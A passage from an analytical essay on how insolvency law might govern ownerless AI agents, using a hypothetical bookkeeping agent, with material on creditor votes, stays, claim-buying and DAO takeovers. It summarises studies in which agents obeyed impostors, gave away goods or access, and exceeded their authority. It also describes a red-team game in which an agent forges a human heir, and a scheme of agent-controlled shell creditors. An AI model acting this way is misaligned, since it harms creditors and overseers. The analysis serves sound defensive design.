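If votes counted only by number, 52 customers holding $31,200 of claims, about a fifth of the total, could decide for everyone. If votes counted only by value and a simple majority were enough, the stranger, the supplier and the host could outvote all 100 customers, because together they hold 60% of the claims by value. When a plan must pass both tests, neither the customers nor the other three claimants can approve it alone. The customers can block any plan, because the other three fall short on both measures.

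To approve a plan, the customers need the votes of either the stranger or both the host and the supplier. The customers and the stranger together hold $100,000, exactly the required two-thirds of the total. If a single customer forgot to vote, and the host and supplier voted against, the plan would have the support of $99,400 out of the $149,400 voted, or 66.5%, and would fail.

Low turnout could do much more damage than that. Someone with $600 at stake who expects perhaps $160 back may reasonably not read a plan. If only two customers voted, the stranger, the host and the supplier would have three of the five votes and almost all of the value, and could approve a plan that both customers opposed. The protection for small creditors works only if they vote or somebody can vote for them.

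*Numerosity Unwound* (2022) points out that the second test, by the statute's plain wording, counts claims, not creditors. A supplier that filed ten invoices as ten separate claims might therefore cast ten votes. The extra votes would matter if only a few customers voted, but not if 100 did.

American law doesn't always have creditors vote on a plan. Radwan (2025) notes that creditors in Chapters 12 and 13, the procedures for family farmers and for individuals with regular income, influence a plan mainly by objecting to it. This is the second degree of say, and the judge decides. For an estate of $90,000, it may suit the claimants better than organising a vote, because one customer with a good objection can do as much as 50. But only the debtor can propose a plan in those chapters, and an ownerless agent has no debtor to do so. Chapter 11 lets other people propose one. A procedure for small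 ownerless agents could combine the two by having an officeholder propose a plan and letting claimants object.

### Should payment rank decide who has a say?

Chapter 11 gives the vote on a plan to creditors who would recover something but not everything, rather than giving the most say to whoever is first in line for the money. A class the plan leaves whole doesn't vote, because the law presumes it accepts. A class that would get nothing doesn't vote either, because the law presumes it rejects, as PolicyRisk's *Title 11, Bankruptcy* explains. If the plan leaves any class worse off, the US Code requires at least one such class to accept it.

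Leaving out creditors who are sure of full payment fits the residual-claimant argument, but it means that the payment order also determines who votes. The next table is based on four hypothetical plans, one for each way of paying out the $90,000 described above.

| Payment order | Who would receive the next dollar | Who would vote on the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Secured first, then pro rata | Customers, host, supplier and stranger | The same four |
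| Ship order | Probably the latest supplier | Nobody |
| Customer money on trust | The lender | At most the lender |
| Flat pro rata | All five | All five |

Under the ship order, the stranger and the lender recover in full and everyone else gets nothing. The plan would fail because no class that lost money could have accepted it, and a court would have to sell or close the agent by some other route. The ship order works for ships partly because a court sells the ship without needing the claimants to agree on a plan.

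The same problem affects any rule that gives control to the residual claimant. Most of the bookkeeping agent's assets are in its wallet, and if these are coins whose price moves, the residual claimant can change from week to week. A 45% fall in the price would reduce the wallet to $49,500, and under a strict version of the rule, control would pass to the lender. If the price recovered a week later, control would pass back to the customers, the host, the supplier and the stranger. An agent can't finish anyone's accounts while its controllers keep changing, so it would be better to fix each claimant's say at the start of the case and change it only if a court agrees.

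Payment rank also depends on factors unrelated to running an agent. Ship crews rank high partly because their work brings the ship home, and accident victims rank high because they didn't choose the risk. Neither reason is evidence that they would be good at deciding whether a bookkeeping service should take new customers. A stranger harmed by the agent may know a lot about the error that caused the loss but nothing else about the business.

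Some decisions aren't about money. If the $30,000 buyer asked for copies of every customer's accounts before the sale, the lender's first claim on the wallet would give it no better right than anyone else to agree. Each customer should decide for their own records. Cryptopia's trusts worked similarly. The judge held that the company had to deal with each customer's share of the coins as that customer directed, but this gave no customer power over the rest of the pool or over the exchange.

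People who use power over an agent should probably move down the order of claims if they cause harm with it. Maritime law already does this to crews. Marshall notes that seafarers' wage claims lose their priority over the claims of people injured by the seafarers' own negligence. Suppose the data supplier persuaded a court to let it instruct the agent, then told the agent to skip a check that slowed down orders for its data. If a second stranger lost $25,000 as a result, the supplier's $30,000 claim should rank behind that loss. American courts can already lower the rank of a lender that takes control of a company for its own benefit. English courts have no general power of this kind, according to Chambers, so Parliament would have to write the rule into any scheme that gave claimants such control.

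## Whether the first party to ask would capture the agent

A payment order is useful only if the money is still there when somebody applies it. While the bookkeeping agent has no owner and no court has taken charge, the data supplier can email the agent and ask for its $30,000 today. If the agent pays, the supplier gets its money ahead of other creditors. The supplier might also ask for the wallet key, or for priority over other customers' work. Granting those requests would be capture, which means one party controls the agent for its own benefit at the expense of others with equal or better claims.

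### Why everyone would want to ask first

In an orderly sale for $30,000, like the court sale in the ship-arrest example, the supplier gets $14,000 and the other unsecured claimants share $56,000.

Now suppose the supplier asks first and the agent pays it in full. The wallet falls to $60,000, which cuts the lender's safety margin from $40,000 to $10,000, and the lender takes its money at once. The agent has little left to run on, the service stops, and the buyer leaves. The last column below shows the same outcome when the host asks first.

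| Claimant | Orderly sale | Supplier asks first | Host asks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender, owed $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Data supplier, owed $30,000 | $14,000 | $30,000 | $4,615 |
| Host, owed $20,000 | $9,333 | $1,667 | $20,000 |
| Customers, owed $60,000 | $28,000 | $5,000 | $9,231 |
| Injured stranger, owed $40,000 | $18,667 | $3,333 | $6,154 |
| Total | $120,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |

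By asking first, the supplier gains $16,000 and costs the customers, the host and the stranger $46,000 in total. The $30,000 difference is the lost sale. The supplier still does better by asking than by waiting. It gets $30,000 if it asks, compared with $14,000 if nobody asks and $4,615 if it waits while the host asks. The host has the same incentive to ask first.

Economists call this a common-pool problem. Fishing crews can empty a lake that would have fed them all for years, because another crew will catch any fish that one leaves behind. Jackson thought creditors would agree in advance to a collective process to avoid this problem.

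The customers' race would be harder to stop than the supplier's. Each customer would prefer a $600 refund to the $280 that an orderly sale would bring, and one refund is too small to shut down the service, so no customer need feel responsible. The wallet holds $40,000 more than the lender's claim, enough for 66 full refunds, and the 67th would start to use up the lender's security.

A human owner who is short of cash may also pay whoever complains loudest, but can say no. Once the owner is gone, only the agent can refuse.

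### How agents respond to people who are not their owners

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents in a live laboratory for two weeks. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to email, chat, files and a computer's command line. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and could change its permissions, but other people could also send it messages. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, and many tried to make them misbehave.

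The agents carried out most requests from people other than their owners, such as listing, creating and moving files, even when the task didn't benefit the owner. One researcher claimed to be short of time and asked for a list of recent emails. The agent sent records of 124 messages, most of them unrelated to that researcher, and later the full text of nine. A request to pay an overdue invoice would look at least as ordinary as these.

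Another researcher had a real grievance because an agent had published several people's names without their consent. The researcher rejected each remedy as too small, and the agent kept offering more until it agreed to leave the chat server. The episode ended only when the owner told the agent it could stay. A supplier with an unpaid invoice also has a real grievance, but an ownerless agent has nobody to step in.

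In two episodes, people gained control of an agent, not just favours from it. One agent rejected an impostor using its owner's name in a channel where it could see that the account was different. In a new private conversation, it accepted the same impostor, deleted its own memory files and gave the impostor administrative access. In the other episode, a researcher got an agent to adopt rules stored in a document that the researcher could still edit. The agent later followed rules added to the document and removed people from the chat server.

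The agents also refused many requests, including requests to forge a sender's address, alter a bank account number in a stored email and pass on disguised instructions to other agents. Two of them rejected an email whose sender claimed to be their real owner and said an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. But they checked this by asking the owner's chat account, which was one of the accounts the impostor had supposedly taken over. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen and did not estimate how often they do, so we can't use their study to estimate how likely the bookkeeping agent would be to pay the supplier.

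### Two shops run by Claude

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office that Claudius, a version of its Claude model, ran with real money. In the first phase, staff talked Claudius into selling goods, notably tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run an office vending business.

For the second phase, the company used newer models, gave Claudius better records and appointed a second agent as its chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was making Claudius follow a procedure and check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The second agent helped much less, probably because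 it ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses.

Claudius also mishandled a staff vote on a name for the shop's new chief executive, an AI agent. One member of staff said, with no evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name. Claudius accepted this, then confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and announced that a member of staff had won the job. Anthropic's team had to take control back. A vote among an ownerless agent's claimants could go wrong in the same way if the agent counted the votes itself.

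The *Wall Street Journal* then tried Claudius in its newsroom for three weeks. In Joanna Stern's account, which To Vima republished, nearly 70 journalists could message the agent. One cited a fake company rule and demanded that it stop charging, and Claudius cut every price to zero. The shop was soon more than $1,000 in the red. A newer version, with a second agent as chief executive, held out until a reporter produced forged board papers suspending the chief executive's powers. Both agents accepted the papers and made everything free again.

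These cases are poor guides to current models. The shops ran on versions of Claude from 2025, the staff and journalists were competing to outwit the agents, and Anthropic said that the model in the newsroom had fewer safeguards than the one its customers use. Anthropic and Andon Labs, which built the shop, also suggested that the long chat history had crowded out the agent's instructions. That could happen to any agent that runs for months without an owner to restart it.

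### Tests of newer models

He, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SEA*, put agents in charge of a user's accounts in simulated payment, shopping, work and other apps. An impostor, played by GPT-5.4, messaged the agent and tried to get money or passwords from it, usually by starting with a small request and then asking for more. In the Chinese-language tasks, the impostor succeeded in 16.9% of cases against GPT-6 and 84.3% against Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The average for the 11 models was about 54%. Ten of them also faced English-language tasks, where the impostor succeeded in 38.8% to 94.4% of cases.

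The agents could often have checked the impostor's story, for example by calling a relative, but on average they checked only about 14.5% of the claims they could have checked. Impostors succeeded much more often in the tasks where checking was impossible, and He and colleagues conclude that being able to check is the main defence. This result bears most directly on ownerless agents. However, the impostors in those tasks also knew much more about the user, so the inability to check may not explain the whole rise.

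An instruction to be careful cut the impostors' success rate against GPT-5.4 in the Chinese tasks from 18.1% to 0.6%, but it also raised the share of genuine requests the model refused from 45% to 55%. A bookkeeping agent that cautious might refuse genuine requests from the supplier and the court officer. When the impostors' messages included direct commands to the model, their success rate against it rose to 45%.

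Agents also exceed their authority when nobody is trying to trick them. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 286 tasks based on real cases of overreach, such as deleting emails when asked only to suggest which ones to delete. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate was 14.0% in runs where the agent consulted its principal before finishing and 21.6% where it did not. Agents that ask may be more careful in general, so the gap doesn't prove that asking prevents overreach, and an ownerless agent has no principal to consult.

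Other results are more encouraging. In *DelegationBench* (2026), models were good at blocking actions they had no authority to take, but often refused permitted ones that looked risky. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on conflicting requests from people whose rank the model could see. On a 100-point scale for choosing the right requests to follow, Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both scored 96.9.

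Some of the models gave in to repeated requests. In a second task, the models had to protect confidential information from people who sometimes falsely claimed to have permission. Claude Sonnet 5's protection score fell from 99.7 in the first round of requests to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol's final protection score was 99.9, but it scored only 60.4 for helping people who did have permission.

Longer rankings are harder to follow. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), frontier models chose correctly only about 40% of the time when instructions carried up to 12 levels of authority. A bookkeeping agent would need fewer levels, but its owner left no ranking of the claimants.

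### What a missing owner changes

Each of these agents had an owner or a simulated user, so none of the studies tests an ownerless one. The owners fixed the problems after the worst episodes, and some agents checked suspicious messages with them. The laboratory agents also rarely acted on their own and tended to ask their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to work independently. If an agent with that habit lost its owner, it might take instructions from the next person who wrote to it, though no one has tested this.

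The bookkeeping agent may run into less trouble, because it has a narrow job and doesn't need access to a command line. Most of its creditors would also be ordinary businesses, whereas the researchers and journalists were trying to break things.

A more basic difference is that the supplier's request is genuine, whereas the studies mostly measured whether agents obey people who have no right to what they ask for. The supplier has unpaid invoices, and the owner's standing instructions are to pay suppliers when their invoices fall due. The agent could therefore start the race by following its instructions, even if it never fell for an impostor.

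### The volunteer who took over event-stream

People, too, sometimes hand over control to the first person who asks. Event-stream was a free JavaScript package that programmers built into their own software. Hundreds of applications used it, and it averaged about two million downloads a week, according to *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident*, by Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues. Its author, Dominic Tarr, had mostly stopped working on it, apart from accepting other people's changes.

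In 2018 a user called right9ctrl, who had already made a series of useful contributions to event-stream, offered to take over the project, and Tarr transferred it, according to CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability*. That September, right9ctrl released a version that depended on a second package containing hidden malicious code. The code targeted Copay, a Bitcoin wallet app, according to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018). It looked for accounts holding more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash and sent their private keys to the attacker.

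People had downloaded the malicious package about eight million times before the backdoor was discovered, according to Grander and Tal's *A Post-Mortem of the Malicious event-stream backdoor*. Most of them were never at risk, because the code did nothing outside Copay. Wayne points out that the backdoor was discovered only because it used an outdated function and somebody noticed. npm, which runs the registry that distributes these packages, heard about it on 26 November. It removed the malicious versions and took over event-stream.

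Tarr was alive, reachable and free to refuse, and right9ctrl's record looked good. Nobody gave the package's users notice or a chance to object. An ownerless agent would be in a weaker position in most of these respects. It would probably have no equivalent of npm, which controlled the registry and so could take the package back in a day. Most volunteers who offer to look after neglected software are honest, and one case can't show how common the dishonest ones are. But thieves have more reason than most people to volunteer to look after a wallet holding $90,000.

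### Freezing old debts

Insolvency law's main answer to the race is a stay. In the United States it starts automatically when somebody files for bankruptcy. Creditors must then stop suing, seizing assets and demanding payment of debts from before the filing, so a creditor gains nothing by asking first. The lender must also wait unless the judge lets it go ahead.

No stay stops creditors from collecting from an ownerless agent until somebody files a case. Its builder could write a similar rule into the wallet's code. If no authorised person signed in for 30 days, the wallet would freeze and stop paying debts that arose before the freeze. The agent would send everyone who demanded money the same reply, giving the amount it had recorded and the date it expected to hear from a court.

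This rule would have no legal force. The supplier could still sue the owner's estate, and the host could still cut off the machine. But it would stop a claimant from winning just by asking first. The rule has to be in the wallet's code, because the evidence from the shops suggests that somebody would eventually persuade the model to ignore it.

A freeze that starts after 30 days also leaves 30 days in which a quick claimant can get paid.

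### Recovering recent payments

A bankruptcy trustee in the United States can often recover money that an insolvent debtor paid to a creditor in the 90 days before the filing. The payment must have been for an existing debt and must have given the creditor more than it would have received in a liquidation. For insiders, such as a company's directors, the period is a year.

Suppose a trustee recovered the supplier's $30,000 after the service had stopped. The wallet would be back to $90,000, and the supplier's share would be $8,000, which is $6,000 less than it would have received by waiting for the orderly sale. Certain recovery would therefore deter the supplier from asking first, but recovery is never certain. If everyone else is waiting, asking first is worthwhile unless the chance of having to return the money is above about 73%.

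For the bookkeeping agent, the chance of recovering the supplier's payment could be close to zero, because the 90 days count back from the filing and the supplier keeps its money if nobody files for four months. A law for ownerless agents should count from the owner's last sign-in instead. Under the usual exceptions, a creditor can generally keep a payment made in the ordinary course of business, which might include invoices an agent paid exactly as its owner had told it to. For business debts, American law also exempts payments to a creditor totalling less than $8,575, which would protect all 66 customers who got their refunds in time.

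English law would be even harder to apply. Its test is whether a desire to put the creditor in a better position influenced the company, and it is difficult to say whose desire that would be after the owner has gone.

The agent could make recovery easier by recording what it paid after the owner's last sign-in, to whom and for which debt. It could also pay old invoices into a holding account that releases the money after 90 days unless a court intervenes. The delay would be especially useful for cryptocurrency payments, which only the recipient can send back.

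### Notice, a deadline and no irreversible acts

Next, the agent needs to tell everyone with a claim about the problem. It could write to all its known claimants on the same day, publish a notice for any it doesn't know about, and accept claims for perhaps 30 days. A claim that arrived on the last day would count as much as one that arrived on the first. The freeze must come before the notice. Otherwise the host, the supplier and 100 customers would all learn on the same morning that there isn't enough money for everyone, while the agent could still pay whoever asked first.

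The deadline should be long enough for people to respond but not much longer, since delay costs money and gives a rich claimant time to buy up other people's claims. A court could also hold back part of the payout for a stranger who discovers the loss late.

Until the deadline, the agent should not take any action that can't be undone, such as handing over the wallet key, selling the service, deleting records, copying itself or replacing its own instructions. Small purchases, like computing for the week, need an exception because they can't be undone either.

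Asking for confirmation is not enough if the agent asks the wrong person. In the laboratory study, one agent wiped its own email setup to protect a secret for somebody who wasn't its owner. It checked twice first, but both times it asked the person who wanted the secret kept, and the owner had to reinstall the email software. A second approval is useful only if it comes from somebody who doesn't benefit from the request, such as an officeholder or a neutral person named by the builder. That person could also approve an early sale if the $30,000 buyer refused to wait.

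### Treating requests as information

AI developers already tell their models to treat what outsiders write as information, not orders. So if the supplier emailed the bookkeeping agent to demand $30,000, the agent would only add the demand to a list of claims, compare the amount with its own records, note any difference and acknowledge the email.

Shapira and colleagues doubt that a model can follow this rule reliably. They think the weakness is structural, because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. The newer tests suggest that they overstate its severity, since the best models resist far more often than the worst. But GPT-6's failure rate of about one in six would still be far too high for an agent whose wallet could be emptied by a single failure.

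A better design would have the model read messages and prepare payments, and a simple program with fixed rules decide whether to release the money. Messages couldn't change the program's decisions, because it would check only the amount, the recipient and the date the debt arose. Anthropic's shop improved after it introduced set procedures, which gives this design some support, although those procedures were instructions to the model and staff could still get round them. But a fixed program couldn't recognise a deserving exception, such as a customer who needs a refund to pay for an urgent tax filing elsewhere.

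### How Python's package index deals with missing owners

Programmers who write in the Python language share their packages through the Python Package Index, known as PyPI. Each package needs a unique name, so an abandoned project can block an active one. Guido van Rossum (2018), who created Python, recalled in *PEP 541* that the mypy project got its name back from an inactive project whose owner had not answered any email. The rules that Python adopted that March, also called PEP 541, work like this:

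1. The index's maintainers try to reach the owner at least three times, using the email addresses in the owner's profile, the package's author field and the project's documentation or home page.
2. They stop trying after six weeks.
3. They treat the project as abandoned only if the owner has not replied, there has been no release for 12 months and the owner has not been active on the project's home page.
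4. Somebody who wants to continue the project must show their own failed attempts to contact the owner, improvements they have made to their own copy, and a good reason why a new name would not do.
5. The maintainers can still say no, and they never reassign a name against the wishes of an owner they can reach.

Much of PyPI's policy would suit an ownerless agent. It fixes in advance how hard maintainers must look for an owner and when they may stop, so under the same rules a claimant couldn't get an agent declared ownerless by sending one unanswered email. The 12-month inactivity test would need changing, because an agent that posts accounts every night always looks active. It should instead measure the time since the owner last did something, such as signing in or changing an instruction.

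PyPI's maintainers try to contact only the owner. When the rules were in draft, Coghlan (2017), in *RFC*, proposed that they also post on the project's public issue page if private messages failed, so that its users could respond. The final rules include only email addresses as contact methods. Coghlan's suggestion is worth adopting for the bookkeeping agent, because the agent's customers may know that its owner is in hospital or that a relative has taken over.

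The fourth step wouldn't have stopped someone like right9ctrl, who had already improved event-stream before taking it over. Six weeks of searching can show that an owner is missing, but not that the person asking is honest. PyPI accepts this risk because a new owner gets only a name and the ability to publish under it, and the maintainers can take both back. Someone who took over an agent might empty its wallet before anyone noticed. Fagan would give an untraceable agent to whoever gets in first because that quickly puts somebody in charge. It would be safer to let anyone start the process but give them no advantage when a court or officeholder decides who takes over.

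### When the freeze does the damage

A freeze can cause the loss it is meant to prevent. If the bookkeeping agent stopped all payments, the host would cut it off and the buyer would leave. The claimants would share $90,000, the same amount the race would have left them. The division would be fairer, with $8,000 for the supplier and $32,000 for the other unsecured claimants, but the $30,000 would still be lost.

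The freeze should therefore cover old debts but let the agent pay for what it needs now. If a six-week search for the owner and 30 days for claims take about ten weeks, and computing and data cost $1,000 a week, keeping the agent running would cost about $10,000. That is worth spending if the chance of a $30,000 sale is better than one in three, even ignoring the service's value to its customers.

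Some customers can't wait ten weeks for their accounts. If 15 of them had filings due during the freeze, finishing their books would cost $3,600, or $240 each. Each would have received $280 in an orderly sale, so the other claimants would lose nothing. If the sale fell through, each would have received only $160, and finishing the books would cost the other claimants $1,200 in total, which seems a reasonable price for 15 filings on time.

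The freeze could also start by mistake. An owner who spent five weeks in hospital would come back to find old invoices unpaid and suppliers worried. The agent should contact the owner repeatedly before the freeze starts, and the owner should be able to end it just by signing in.

Every exception also gives someone a new way to get paid ahead of the others. The host might agree to run the agent for another ten weeks only if it first received the $20,000 for its old bills. American bankruptcy law stops utilities from cutting off a bankrupt customer over old debts if the customer gives enough assurance that it will pay for new service, but the rule applies only in a bankruptcy case and may not cover a computing host. Without that protection, the other claimants would do better to give in, and the host would know it. Paying the host in full and completing the sale would leave $50,000 for the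 customers, the supplier and the stranger, about 38% of their claims, against 27% if the machine were shut down. A builder could remove most of the host's leverage by arranging a second host in advance and keeping an up-to-date backup there. The agent could then pay cash for new computing at the second host and leave the old bill to be settled with the other claims.

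## False claims, bought claims and people with no claim at all

A freeze and a deadline can stop creditors from racing one another, but some claims may still be fake, and some people may buy claims to gain power over the agent rather than to collect the money. Strangers whom the agent will injure in the future can't file a claim yet.

### How a court tests a claim

A creditor in an American bankruptcy files a proof of claim, a short form that sets out how much the debtor owes and why. Under the US Code, the claim counts as valid unless somebody with an interest in the case objects. If somebody does, a judge holds a hearing and decides.

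Accepting claims unless someone objects costs little when most claims are honest and the debtor's managers know whom the business owes. The bookkeeping agent has no managers. Suppose 50 people who never used it each claim a $600 refund and nobody objects. The unsecured claims rise from $150,000 to $180,000, and the false claimants collect $6,667 of the $40,000 left after the lender's share. Each real customer loses about $27, which is too little to make an objection worthwhile. But an officeholder who spent $20 checking each of the 150 customer claims would spend $3,000 and save the genuine creditors $6,667.

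Judges examine claims by insiders, such as directors and controlling owners, more closely because an insider could have arranged a debt on generous terms or invented it. American courts can lower the rank of an insider's or controlling lender's claim for unfair conduct, while German law ranks most shareholders' loans behind ordinary debts without any finding of unfairness. Insiders' votes also don't count when a judge checks whether a class that would lose money has accepted a Chapter 11 plan. The U.S. Supreme Court case *U.S. Bank N.A. v. Village at Lakeridge* (2018) involved this rule.

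Lakeridge had two creditors, a bank that rejected its plan and its own parent company, MBP, which was an insider. According to the Federalist Society's *U.S. Bank National Association v. Village at Lakeridge*, an MBP board member persuaded a retired surgeon with whom she was romantically involved to buy MBP's claim for $5,000. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides US Bank NA v Village at Lakeridge LLC* gives the claim's face value as $2.76 million. The surgeon voted for the plan.

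The bankruptcy judge held that the surgeon was not an insider, because he had made a speculative investment and the couple lived apart and managed their money separately. According to the bank's brief, as summarised by Law Journal Newsletters (2018), MBP offered the claim to nobody else, and the surgeon later refused up to $60,000 for it. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the result in 2018, but it ruled only on how far appeal courts should defer to such a finding. Four justices questioned the insider test itself, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Supreme Court Says Insider Status Is Reviewed for Clear Error*. An insider may therefore be able to avoid the voting rule by selling to a friend, as long as the judge accepts that the friend is independent.

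### ERC-42424 and the agent that inherits itself

Hu and Fangting imagine an agent that supplies its own human owner. They developed ERC-42424, their fictional inheritance standard dated 20 February 2035, as a game between a "blue team" that writes rules and a "red team" that attacks them. They played both sides with the help of language models, in six stages:

1. *The agent earns money.* It sends the surplus to its owner.
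2. *The owner dies.* The agent carries on.
3. *The blue team writes the standard.* Once a registry accepts proof of death, the agent passes to the named heir, failing that to whoever verified humans elect, and failing that into common ownership.
4. *The red team attacks the proof of death.* It bribes witnesses to declare a living owner dead, and the standard itself hands over the agents. It can also hide a real death, so that whoever has the dead owner's key keeps collecting the profits. Worst of all, a rule that transfers valuable agents when somebody dies gives the heir a reason to kill them.
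5. *The blue team adds checks.* Several independent witnesses must each put down a deposit, the supposedly dead owner has time to prove otherwise, and every transfer takes effect after a delay.
6. *The agent inherits itself.* It sets up an empty collective, buys identity credentials on a grey market and hires people to pass the biometric checks. It then names this invented human as its heir. When the real owner dies, the register shows a verified human owner whom nobody can ever meet.

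Hu and Fangting conclude that the game has no stable end, because every stronger identity check makes a forged identity more valuable. They also admit that the fixes in stage five bring back the notaries and courts that blockchains were meant to replace. The game shows how an attack could work, but not how often anyone would try it. Its sixth stage depends on a registry that accepts credentials without an in-person check. A judge could require a claimant to attend a hearing and explain how they came to own the agent, which would be harder to fake than a credential.

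### Creditors that the agent controls

A creditor is easier to fake than an heir, because ERC-42424 requires an heir to be a living human, while a creditor can be a company.

*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) defends earlier work showing that American company law can give software the basic powers of a legal person. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) explains one way to do this. Somebody forms two companies, puts the same software in charge of both, makes each company the only owner of the other, and withdraws. Each company still has an owner, so the rules for companies without one don't apply. LoPucki also formed a Delaware corporation whose certificate put another company in charge instead of a board of directors, and the state accepted it.

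Where the law requires a human director, agencies supply "nominee directors" who agree to follow instructions. LoPucki cites two people who each appeared in company records as a director of more than 4,000 companies. Most American states didn't ask who owned a new company, so they couldn't tell whether a human controlled it. Congress passed a disclosure law in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

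The bookkeeping agent, or somebody who had talked it into cooperating, could use such companies to outvote its real creditors. The agent has 103 unsecured claims worth $150,000. Suppose 104 new companies file invoices totalling $300,000, and all of them match the agent's records. The new companies would hold just over half the claims by number and exactly two-thirds by value, enough to approve a plan by themselves. Setting them up would cost $7,280 at the lowest formation fee LoPucki found, $70 each. If nobody objected, they would also collect $26,667 of the $40,000 available to unsecured creditors, and each real customer's payout would fall from $160 to $53.

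This fraud remains hypothetical, but comparing claims with the debtor's own books would not expose it, because the agent writes the books. Tracing payments would help only if somebody looked at the whole pattern. The agent could pay a company $10,000 for a fictitious service, borrow the money back, and repeat this ten times. The blockchain would then show $100,000 of loans, although the company had lent the agent nothing overall.

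An officeholder could reduce the risk by requiring outside evidence, such as the computing host's usage logs, for any debt that arose after the owner last signed in. Anyone who could not show they were independent of the agent would rank last and have no vote. Honest newcomers would have some extra paperwork. A register like the one Arbel and colleagues propose, which ties each AI-run company to a human owner, might show that the same person was behind both debtor and creditor. But Pearson points out that an agent could pay a person to open an account for it. It could also pay someone to register as a company's owner.

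### Buying claims to gain control

Genuine claims can also end up with people who want something other than repayment. Investors often buy the debts of a bankrupt company at a discount, which can suit a creditor who would rather have cash now. But a buyer with enough claims can block any plan it dislikes.

American judges can disregard a vote that a creditor did not cast in good faith. Congress introduced this rule in 1938, after Conrad Hilton and his partners bought claims against a hotel company in Waco, Texas, to block a plan that would have leased the hotel to somebody else. The appeal court had decided that it had no power to question their motives.

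The satellite company DISH tried something similar in the bankruptcy of DBSD, which was developing mobile satellite services. DISH owned part of a direct competitor of DBSD. After DBSD proposed a plan, DISH bought an entire class of its senior debt at full price and voted against the plan. Internally, DISH discussed obtaining "a blocking position" and controlling the bankruptcy. The bankruptcy judge disregarded DISH's vote, and an appeal court agreed in 2011, because DISH was trying to acquire DBSD's radio spectrum rather than protect its loan.

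Courts use this power sparingly. Creditors may vote selfishly, and buying claims in order to approve or defeat a plan is not bad faith in itself. Whoever challenges a vote must prove that the voter had an improper motive, which DISH's own emails made much easier to do.

Suppose a rival bookkeeping firm wants the agent closed so that the agent's customers need a new bookkeeper. No sale looks likely, so each customer expects $160. The rival offers $200 per claim and buys 52 of the 103 claims for $10,400. American courts have let a buyer keep a vote for each claim it buys, so the rival can block any plan with its 52 votes against the other creditors' 51. It also collects $8,320 on its claims, so its power to block costs it only $2,080. Nobody would find it worthwhile to go to court over the rival's motives.

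A simpler rule for small ownerless agents would let people sell their right to payment but not their vote. A buyer who only wanted the money would still pay close to $160, but the rule would keep out a buyer who hoped to organise a rescue. That might matter if the original customers didn't bother to vote.

### Votes for sale in abandoned collectives

Takeovers of neglected DAOs, online collectives whose members vote through code, show what can happen when nobody can disregard a hostile vote. In February 2022 someone who held many voting tokens took over Build Finance, a collective that funded cryptocurrency projects and had given its members few updates for months. According to The Block's *Build Finance DAO suffers 'hostile governance takeover,' loses $470,000* (2022), the attacker proposed taking control of the collective's ability to create new tokens. A moderator warned members, and they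 voted the proposal down.

The attacker then moved the tokens to another wallet and tried again. The automated alert in the members' chat channel missed the new proposal, which passed on 10 February. The attacker created more than a million tokens, exchanged them for other people's money in trading pools and emptied much of the treasury, causing a total loss of about $470,000. The team contacted the attacker but recovered nothing. According to Specbranch's *Who Controls a DAO?* (2022), only about 5,000 of the 130,000 tokens originally issued were used to vote. The paper also raises the argument that the attacker was the elected manager under the collective's own rules.

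Indexed Finance had a smaller treasury, close to the size of the bookkeeping agent's wallet. Its main contributors had stopped work after a theft of about $16 million in 2021. In November 2023 someone submitted an untitled proposal to drain what remained. Blockworks' *Blackmail thwarts $90K ‘hostile governance attack’ on DAO* puts the treasury at about $92,000 and the value of the tokens needed for a valid vote at about $4,000. An observer noticed the proposal and demanded 40% of the proceeds to keep quiet. When the attacker refused, the observer told Laurence Day, a former contributor, who appealed to 30,000 followers on X. Members defeated the proposal by about $90 worth of votes.

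A second attacker soon followed. By then, according to The Block's *Indexed DAO to distribute remaining treasury after defeating hijack attempts*, members had given themselves the power to destroy the treasury. The attacker asked for half of it. Dillon Kellar, one of the founders, offered $10,000 and threatened to burn the whole treasury if the attacker refused. The attacker accepted with four hours left. The founders took back control and planned to give the remaining money to victims of the 2021 theft.

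Luck played a large part in the rescue, which depended on a blackmailer and on a former contributor who was still paying attention. Other neglected collectives have done worse. According to the security firm Neodyme, an attacker hid a malicious proposal among spam proposals at Synthetify, an inactive collective, in October 2023, and nobody opposed it. Blockworks reports that a collective on the Solana blockchain lost $230,000 that month, apparently in the same attack.

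Creditors' claims would be harder to exploit in this way. Together, Indexed Finance's tokens controlled its treasury, but they were cheap because they didn't entitle holders to a share of it. A claim on the bookkeeping agent comes with a right to payment, so control costs more. Buying $100,000 of its unsecured claims, two-thirds of the total, would cost about $26,700 if they sold for what creditors could expect to recover. American law guarantees any creditor who votes against a Chapter 11 plan at least as much as a liquidation would pay, so a majority can't vote to take that money from the minority. If an agent's code carried out whatever its claimants voted for, the minority would lack that protection unless the builder wrote it in.

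### Who would vote to stop a harmful agent?

Even if every claim is genuine and nobody has bought any, claimants may want to keep a harmful agent running. Suppose the bookkeeping agent could make a $30,000 profit by trading for another year, but its errors would cost strangers $60,000, perhaps because banks lent money to businesses based on its incorrect accounts. Stopping it would be better overall. The table shows what everyone would receive if the agent stopped now, and three possible results if it continued.

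| Claimant | Stop now | Continue, later victims miss the deadline | Continue, later victims share pro rata | Continue, later victims paid just after the lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
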